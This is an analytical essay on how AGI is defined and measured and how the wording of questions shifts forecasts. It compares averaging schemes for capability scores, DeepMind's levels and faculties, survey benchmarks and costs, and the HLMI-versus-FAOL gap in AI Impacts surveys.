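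Tests designed for people can also measure the wrong thing in a machine. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When the same puzzles were described in text, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A psychologist can assume that a person with normal eyesight sees the patterns, but a machine's low score may reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

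### What the average hides

Suppose System A scores 57 in all ten domains, while System B scores 100 in five and 14 in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 57, the same as GPT-5's total, although B does very poorly in half the domains. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 57 for A but only about 37 for B. If one of B's 14s dropped to 0, its arithmetic mean would fall only to about 56, but its geometric mean would fall to 0.

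Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets great strengths cancel out failures that would cripple a system. Fourati's alternative starts from a family of averages,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. System A still gets 57, but System B gets about 39.

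The published scores fall much further. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 drops from 58 to 24. Fourati used 58 as GPT-5's starting total, but the current version of the definition lists 57. As support, Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason for the percentage of puzzles solved to match an average over ten abilities.

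Fourati's score is also very sensitive to how a grader treats a near-total failure. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16. If GPT-5 had earned 1% in that domain, its geometric mean would be about 39 and its final score would rise from 24 to about 36, while its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point.

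How much the average should penalize a weak ability depends on whether other abilities can make up for it. A notebook can help someone with a poor memory, but only if they can understand what it says. AI companies make up for missing long-term memory by letting models take in very long texts at once, and for unreliable recall by letting them search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that long texts are expensive and inadequate for work that builds up over days or weeks. Long texts may be adequate for an afternoon's work. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total, and Fourati concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

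The averaging rule matters less near the top of the scale. A system that scores 95 has lost only five points, so it must score at least 50% in its worst domain, and its geometric mean must be at least 93. In October 2025, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, used this threshold for a forecast. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased this confidence. A threshold of 90 would have been much riskier, because a system could reach it without being able to store any new long-term memories.

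### Levels of AGI

A single total also mixes up how many things a system can do with how well it does them. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates the two separately. It classifies a system as either narrow or general and places its performance at one of five levels above "no AI".

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
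|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | In the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

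The paper's fifth version renames Level 4 "Exceptional". A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills but not physical work. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as Emerging AGI.

People who seem to disagree about AGI can use these levels to check whether they actually do. Agüera y Arcas's claim that the early language models were AGI matches the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso and consider Competent AGI the closest match to many other definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the Competent level.

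It isn't ready to serve as resolution criteria, though, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They say only that the share will probably be very high but below 100%. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks. This would catch systems that had only prepared for the old ones, but forecasters would be predicting performance on a test that didn't exist yet.

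The scheme also has no category for a system that is fairly general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized it for treating generality as all or nothing. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five grades of generality. An agent reaches the fourth when it can work successfully in most human cognitive domains.

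### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included several people who had worked on the levels set out what a general system should be able to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

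The list overlaps heavily with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it treats metacognition and social skill as separate faculties. DeepMind's team doesn't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, and would instead measure it across all the faculties.

To test a system, evaluators would first give it unpublished, independently checked tests of every faculty. They would then give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. Finally, they would plot the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. They would not combine the results into one score, so a high result in one faculty couldn't obscure a low result in another.

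A system that beat the median person in all ten faculties would do something few people can. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher, but it must still be well below half.

Many of the tests still had to be written. DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half the list. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

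Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would test a system with its built-in tools, because users get the whole product and outsiders often can't separate its parts. But they acknowledge that if a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test no longer measures its memory. A product that relies on search could therefore do well under one approach and badly under the other, so a question writer has to say which tools are allowed.

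### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale can capture how intelligent an AI is. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Any formula for combining them is therefore partly arbitrary, and another equally plausible formula will give the same system a very different score.

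AI has been called "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, so a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has general intelligence. One absurd mistake doesn't rule it out either, since people have general intelligence and still fall for optical illusions.

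Existing scores show that results depend on arbitrary choices of formula. GPT-5 scores 57 or 24 depending on the type of average. Hendrycks and colleagues count long-term storage and retrieval as two abilities. If they had counted them as one, as the standard psychological list does, and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so an otherwise flawless system with no senses or body would score 50%.

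A defender of scores can accept all this and still argue that forecasters need an agreed scale more than a perfect one. The decathlon's points table is also arbitrary, since nobody can prove how many centimeters of high jump equal a second in the 1,500 meters. Officials can still use it to decide the winner because everyone accepts the table before the competition starts.

Some conclusions also hold under any weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in each of the ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Likewise, a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 under any weights and any of Fourati's averages, so the weights affect how far a system seems to be from 100 but not whether it has reached it.

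This reply works only if people agree on the list of domains, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any list is the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that workarounds make AI's abilities seem too uneven to understand, when tests can identify the specific weaknesses. They have a good case for the weaknesses their tests cover, such as poor memory storage, but a system could get full marks and still fail at something the list leaves out.

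Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect machines to keep some weaknesses as long as they are built differently from people. If so, a question that requires human-level scores in every domain might resolve long after AI had transformed the economy, or never. Seven months before the ten-domain definition, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raised a similar problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), writing that AGI has "no clear finish line" because abilities arrive at different times. They advised policymakers to watch for three dangerous abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully automated AI research.

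### Choosing between abilities and tasks

Breaking general intelligence into abilities is most useful to a forecaster who wants to know what is holding AI back. Khoja and Hiscott asked what it would take for GPT-5 to earn each of its missing points. On part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%, so Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the gap. They thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, and a fairly modest one. Someone who thinks their forecast is too early can say which of these judgments they disagree with. A failed task is less informative, because a system that can't run an office for a month may have forgotten its instructions, planned badly or misread the screen.

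Ability scores also suit questions about the distant future. Many of today's jobs may be gone by 2050, but people will probably still need to remember and plan.

Tasks are better than mental abilities for forecasting AI's effects on jobs and wages. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and it leaves out the physical skills needed to drive a taxi or fold laundry. A system with a low score can replace workers in an occupation that needs only its strong abilities, and a system with a high score may cost more than the workers it would replace.

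Defining the event by tasks also makes it easier to tell whether it has happened, since outsiders can count taxi rides but may wait years for someone to publish new ability scores. A forecaster can still use both, for example by asking whether an AI can keep a small firm's books for a year without help and treating the trend in long-term memory scores as good evidence for the answer.

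## Setting the bar for human-level performance

A definition of AGI also needs to set the level of human performance the AI must match, and it may limit what the AI can cost. For example, an AI that keeps a small firm's books for a year might have to match a trainee, a typical bookkeeper or the best bookkeeper in the city, and it might have to cost less than any of them.

Company definitions leave most of these choices open, including the three compared in *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, and Google describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In all three, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or someone chosen at random. The charter dates from 2018, and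 OpenAI gave AGI less weight in the principles it published this year, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The wording can still have legal consequences. *Pathways to AGI* notes that recent filings between Elon Musk and OpenAI made definitions of AGI a basis for court rulings.

Survey writers have to be more specific because respondents must give a year for the event. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom coined the term because people associated existing terms with particular groups and opinions. The AI Impacts surveys kept the term but made the definition much stricter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used another definition.

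Three recent surveys have their own versions. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey by the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project that asked about HLMI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives the views of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

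| Definition | People to beat | Share of the work | Physical work | Cost | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A typical human | Most professions | Included | No limit | The machine exists |
| HLMI in Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Human workers | Every task | Included | Lower than human workers | Machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them |
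| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | The median person paid to do each task | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Included | No limit | Machines are able to do the work |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | No limit | Not stated |
| AI Futures survey, 2024–25 | Human workers | Every cognitive task | Excluded | Lower than human workers | The machine exists |
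| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Human workers | Over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | Included | Lower than human workers | Machines could be built to do the work |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | The 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | At most five times human labor | A system is on the market |

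### The people to beat

A "typical human" is a poor standard for skilled work. Most people can't land an airliner or remove an appendix, so under a literal reading, a machine that can't do these things either would meet the standard. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical pilot or surgeon. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was, but the organizers persuaded them to answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the machine with people who are paid to do the task.

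*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any human standard because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't be the basis for a theoretical definition. This matters less for a forecasting question, which only needs a comparison that a judge can carry out, such as giving the same accounts and software to a machine and to a hundred working bookkeepers.

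The writer would still have to choose which bookkeeper the machine must beat. Suppose the median bookkeeper makes six mistakes in a year's accounts and the one at the 90th percentile makes two. A machine that makes four mistakes beats the median worker, as Zhang and colleagues require, but fails the panel's standard. The choice matters little in a job that nearly everyone does equally well, but it matters more as the gap between the median and the best workers grows.

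Workers also get better as their tools improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describes an extreme case in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. The report avoids this problem by comparing AGI with today's humans. The HLMI definition requires machines to be "unaided" but doesn't specify what tools the workers can use. If accountants in 2035 all use AI assistants, a machine may have to outperform an accountant who is using one to meet the definition.

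The panel's definition prevents this by fixing human performance at its 2025 level. But a judge in 2045 will need good records of how well people worked in 2025. Nobody keeps such records for most occupations, so someone would have to collect them soon.

### What the percentages measure

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most people work in. Suppose an economy has ten professions, and 60 of its 100 workers are drivers. A machine that can do every job except driving covers nine of the ten professions, but it can't do the work of most people. A machine that can only drive can do the work of most people, even though it covers just one profession.

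OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous in a similar way, because a judge could measure work by wages, hours or number of tasks. If desk jobs accounted for 55% of all wages, software that did those jobs could meet the definition without any robots, but it might fall short if the judge counted hours instead.

Two definitions that both use 90% can describe different events. Suppose there are ten occupations with ten tasks each, and AI can do 90 of the 100 tasks. If one task is missing from every occupation, each employer still needs people. If all ten missing tasks belong to one occupation, AI can fully replace the workers in the other nine. The panel's definition requires AI to do 90% of the tasks in each occupation, so the first pattern meets it. The safety leaders' definition requires AI to fully automate over 90% of roles, which is closer to the second.

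This matters for anyone who uses the forecasts to plan for unemployment. AGI by the panel's definition could arrive while every office still employed people to do the tenth of the work that machines couldn't. Those people might be very productive, and there might be far fewer of them, but the definition doesn't imply that any occupation has disappeared.

### Why "all" is much harder than "90%"

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 95% chance of being able to do each of 100 tasks by some year. If the tasks are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance that AI can do all 100 is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. The chance that it can do at least 90 is about 99%. The forecast can therefore go from almost certainly no to almost certainly yes when the bar drops from all 100 tasks to 90, even though the forecaster's opinion of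 each task is the same.

At the other extreme, all 100 tasks succeed or fail together, so the chance that all succeed and the chance that at least 90 succeed are both 95%. In an intermediate case, the tasks form ten independent families of ten, and the tasks within each family succeed or fail together.

| How the tasks are related | Chance of all 100 | Chance of at least 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 99% |
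| Ten independent families of ten | 60% | 91% |
| All succeed or fail together | 95% | 95% |

Linking the tasks makes "all" more likely and "at least 90" somewhat less likely, because it raises the chance of both no failures and many failures. When tasks are independent, a few failures are almost inevitable but a large number is very unlikely.

Progress on different tasks would be more closely linked if one general system did them all than if separate specialist systems did. If a single model struggled with long jobs because it forgot its instructions, better memory could bring dozens of tasks within reach at once, and without it they would all stay out of reach. A hundred specialist systems would each need their own data, testing and customers, so a forecaster could infer less about drafting contracts from success at reading X-rays.

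Someone who expects AGI to come from one general system should usually put the dates for mastering 90% of the list and all of it closer together than someone who expects a collection of specialists. The difference is only one of degree, because specialist systems often rely on the same chips, research and investors, so a shortage of money could hold them all back. A general system also has uneven abilities, so it can master most of the list while failing at a few items for unrelated reasons.

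The gap between AI doing 90 of 100 tasks and doing all 100 can be many years. Suppose the tasks are independent, and the chance that any given task is still out of reach halves every five years. AI has an even chance of doing at least 90 once the chance for each task falls to about 11%. For an even chance of doing all 100, it has to fall to 0.7%, which takes another 20 years. The gap would probably be longer for a real list, because its tasks aren't equally hard.

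The panel's definition is stricter than its 90% figure makes it look, because it applies to "every" occupation. If 200 occupations each had an independent 99% chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be only 13%. Office jobs share many tasks, such as writing emails and checking figures, so the real chance should be higher. Still, one difficult occupation could delay the event for years after machines had mastered the rest.

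It isn't clear that survey respondents take such differences into account. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave the "over 90%" wording to one group of researchers, whose combined forecast reached 50% in 2060. They gave AI Impacts' older "every task" wording to 49 people who had answered it three years earlier, and that group's forecast reached 50% in 2076. The stricter wording should get a later date, and here it did. But in 2016 a much larger group had given 2058 for the same strict wording, slightly earlier than the 2060 for the lenient one. These dates can't isolate the effect of the wording, because each group had different people and one had only 49.

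### Cost and availability

A machine that does a job well may be too expensive to use, and definitions differ on whether it still counts. Suppose an accountant costs an employer $60 an hour and a machine does the same work for $200. The machine passes the panel's test, which allows up to $300, but it doesn't count as HLMI, which must be cheaper than the worker. OpenAI's charter sets no cost limit, so even a machine that cost $10,000 an hour could qualify.

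For software, the difference between the panel's limit and the HLMI limit may not matter for long. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a system that costs five times as much as a worker would cost the same after about 14 months. The report warns that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which could offset some of the saving. Robots are unlikely to become cheaper as quickly because they also need motors, joints and repairs.

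The panel's limit applies to inference cost, which is the cost of running the AI once it has been trained. An employer may also have to pay people to check the AI's work. If an AI does an hour's worth of accounting for $20 and an accountant paid $60 an hour then spends half an hour checking it, the total cost is $50. A question about when employers will find AI worth buying should include the cost of checking.

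A question writer also has to say whether AI must be doing the work or only be able to do it. The AI Impacts survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Defining AI Agents* points out that DeepMind's levels of AGI also require only the potential to replace human labor. The panel's definition is slightly more demanding because the system must be commercially available. An AI that a company keeps for its own staff wouldn't count, however capable, but one on sale would count even if nobody bought it.

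Readers can easily mistake a forecast of feasibility for a forecast of adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the AI Impacts forecast for full automation of labor, a related question about whole occupations, as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's definition required only that machines could be built to do the work. A government that made this mistake would expect machines to take over the work sooner than the forecast implies, because the respondents did not allow for the years employers would need to buy the machines and reorganize around them.

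### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, by the panel's definition, would exist before 2100. A majority vote of the panel would decide whether it did. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

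The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and their median probability of that is 80%. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives its survey respondents' median as 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, 20 years earlier than the panel's experts expected. The survey set a harder target than the panel did, so an easier target can't explain the difference. The panel's definition covers only 90% of cognitive tasks and lets machines cost five times as much as workers, while the survey required them to be cheaper.

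The more likely explanation is who answered the survey. The organizers promoted the AI Futures survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew, and 421 people chose to take part between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most were fairly junior. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad results from HLMI, such as human extinction, above 10%. People who already think powerful AI is close and dangerous have more reason to fill in such a survey.

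These respondents did forecast several AI test scores for 2025 quite accurately. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results don't favor the earlier date, although the AI Futures Project remarks that the accuracy would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for 2030. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about how much those scores have to do with replacing workers.

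The safety leaders' median was 2033, even though their definition includes physical work. One respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. That gap is far shorter than the roughly 32 years that Rosa and Tomas both expected between capable software and capable robots. The safety leaders are also a selected group. Commenters under the survey objected that the meeting's guests mostly came from one part of the AI safety community, and that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to work on its dangers.

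Older surveys show that a lower bar doesn't reliably produce an earlier date. Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for AI that could do most professions. Ten years later, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance that AI could do every task by 2047, only seven years after the 2040 date. They also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. A chart that plotted the two surveys' dates together would mix the effect of the different bars with those of substantial AI progress and a change in respondents.

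Short descriptions of a survey can also set a different bar from the survey itself. Epoch AI describes the AI Futures question as covering every task, "seemingly including robotics", but the question specified every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the panel's full definition in the main text, while a footnote describes AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A machine could beat nine professionals out of ten and still perform well below the best one. Anyone comparing forecasts should therefore use the wording that respondents saw.

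### One person or a whole workforce

No single person could meet a standard that covers every task. The best surgeon probably can't rewire a house or interpret between Hungarian and Japanese. Someone who took three years to learn each of the 702 occupations in Frey and Osborne's study would need about 2,100 years. It therefore seems odd to require a machine to meet that standard before calling it human-level.

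Hendrycks and colleagues accept this objection. Their standard is one well-educated adult, and they reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything well-educated adults know and can do. They describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

The reply is that an "every task" standard describes a workforce rather than one person. A hospital doesn't need a surgeon who can also fix the elevators, because it employs someone else for that. To replace the whole staff, machines have to do each job as well as the worker who holds it. AI as capable as one educated adult might be unable to do the surgeon's work or the elevator mechanic's, so the hospital couldn't infer from its arrival when it could run without people.

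Comparing AI with a workforce is also reasonable because software is easy to copy. A person who knows two trades must split their working hours between them, while a company with an AI that knows both can run a thousand copies of it in each. The AI could therefore have a much larger effect on the economy than a versatile person, even if its breadth is no greater.

The objection does show that "human-level" is a misleading name for this standard. *From AGI to ASI* sets AGI at the level of the median individual and adds that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. By those definitions, AI Impacts' respondents were forecasting something well beyond AGI when they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

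A workforce can also do more together than its members can do separately. *From AGI to ASI* reserves ASI, its term for superintelligence, for a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. HLMI only has to beat workers task by task, though coordinating thousands of colleagues is one of the tasks that some workers do.

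*The Relativity of AGI* takes the objection further, arguing that people aren't general in any formal sense because they fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic on a huge scale. A workforce gets around this weakness by using computers. The question therefore has to specify which tools people may use, whether the comparison is with one person or a workforce.

A writer can avoid much of this dispute by replacing "human-level" with a specific comparison. A question about jobs could use "better than the median person paid to do each task, with the tools of 2025", while a question about how closely a machine's abilities resemble a person's could use "at least as capable as a well-educated adult in each of ten mental abilities". AI could meet these two standards decades apart, in either order.

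## How the wording of a question moves the forecast

Even when a question makes a specific comparison, rewording it may change people's forecasts a lot. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and others when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). Both definitions are fairly precise and describe nearly the same event, yet the forecasts are decades apart.

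### Every task and every occupation

The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is reached when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to that standard. Like HLMI, FAOL depends only on whether this is feasible, not on whether the machines are adopted.

In all three surveys, respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it shouldn't come later. An electrician's job is made up of tasks, and the whole job is also one long task, so machines that can do every task can do every job. FAOL might even come a little earlier, since it requires only that someone could build the machines.

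| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table. The difference probably comes from rounding, since the survey's original report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives the forecast as 122 years in the main text and 120 in the abstract.

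The 2023 forecasts also conflict with those for single occupations. HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, including those of surgeons and AI researchers, yet its forecast date is years earlier than the dates for those two occupations.

### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. Differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain it, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and collected 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023. The gap also doesn't come from the statistics used to combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, lists the median answers to the 2023 questions before any processing, and they already show the gap.

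| What the survey asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Researchers who feared a war or an economic collapse might have given later dates for FAOL. But the fear would have to be extreme to explain the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event and a disruption would prevent it, lowering the chance of it happening within 20 years from 30% to 2% requires a 93% chance of such a disruption.

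AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) makes this explanation even less likely. It gives median chances within 20 years of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, and disruption could explain that difference only if its chance were 99.9%. Yet the FAOL group, who weren't told to assume that science would continue, gave a 60% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years and 91.5% within 50. People who expected science to collapse wouldn't have given those answers. The missing assumption may explain a few years of the gap, but not most of it.

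The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated don't fit another possible explanation, that "occupation" makes people think of physical work, which they expect robots to master slowly. In 2023, the largest categories were computing and mathematics with 91 answers, the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. Apart from healthcare, most of these are desk jobs. Respondents also expected the job of AI researcher, which doesn't require a robot body, to outlast the arrival of HLMI.

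The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked one group about HLMI first. The other group first gave forecasts for a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be fully automatable and gave a forecast for it before answering the FAOL question. In 2016, the median time to a 50% chance was 100 years for the job they had just named and 90 years for all jobs, compared with 40 years for HLMI. They seem to have based their FAOL answer on the hardest job they could think of.

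That may be a sensible way to answer, since all occupations can't be automatable until the hardest one is. On this view the HLMI group went wrong, because nothing reminded them how much "every task" includes. But the FAOL group weren't entirely consistent either. Their median date for all jobs was ten years earlier than their median for a single job, which couldn't have happened if each person had dated all jobs at least as late as the single one.

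The choice of words may also matter. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined, while a job also includes deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for the result. Grace (2017) similarly says in *Some survey results!* that the survey's occupation "math researcher" should take longer to automate than its narrow task "math research". "Occupation" may also bring employers, licenses and customers to mind, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. That could be why Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL as requiring deployment.

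The surveys can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of question order, because everyone who saw the "occupation" wording had just thought about specific jobs.

Weakly held opinions probably make both effects larger. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next 14 months, while the HLMI date moved by 1 year and then 13. But weak opinions alone would scatter the answers in both directions, and FAOL came out later than HLMI all three times, so something about the occupations version must push people toward later dates.

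### Asking for a year or for a probability

Wording can also move the forecast when the event and its definition stay the same. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each event (its "fixed-probabilities" framing). It asked the other half how likely each event was within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (its "fixed-years" framing).

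Asking how many years it will take to reach a fixed probability should give the same forecast as asking for the probability within a fixed number of years. If Rosa thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" to the first question and "50%" to the second. In 2023, however, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (around 2040) in the group given fixed probabilities and after 34 years (around 2057) in the group given fixed years.

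The same effect appears with more familiar events. For retail salespeople, the median forecast among people given fixed years was a 50% chance by 2043, which was later than about 85% of the answers from people given fixed probabilities. Grace reports that most of the questions showed the effect in earlier tests on online workers, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

One plausible reason is that asking for the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening implies that it will almost certainly happen eventually. Someone asked for a probability can instead answer 0%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that earlier research on forecasting gives no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so AI Impacts treats the two equally and combines them.

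Combining answers to fixed-probability and fixed-year questions makes comparisons with older surveys harder, because those mostly used fixed probabilities. AI Impacts published an HLMI date of 2047, seven years later than the 2040 date from Müller and Bostrom's survey. But the AI Impacts respondents who were given fixed probabilities also gave about 2040, so the difference is partly a result of how AI Impacts asked.

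### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date by fitting a curve to each researcher's three answers, averaging the curves from both framings, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The date therefore may not match any researcher's answer. AI Impacts calculated the dates for the 39 tasks in the same way.

Suppose a researcher gives the median answers for HLMI, which are a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A program fits a gamma distribution to these three points. The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution starts at 0% today and rises toward 100%, often with a long tail. Its density is f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k)θᵏ), where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve over time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total area 1. The chance of the event within t years, F(t), is the area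 under this density from 0 to t. The program picks the k and θ that minimize the sum of (F(t) − p)² over the three points, where p is the probability the researcher gave.

In the example, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits well, giving about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. But a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three points. Adamczewski found one researcher who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Bad fits like this have little effect on the combined forecast, which is almost the same when the curves pass exactly through all three points.

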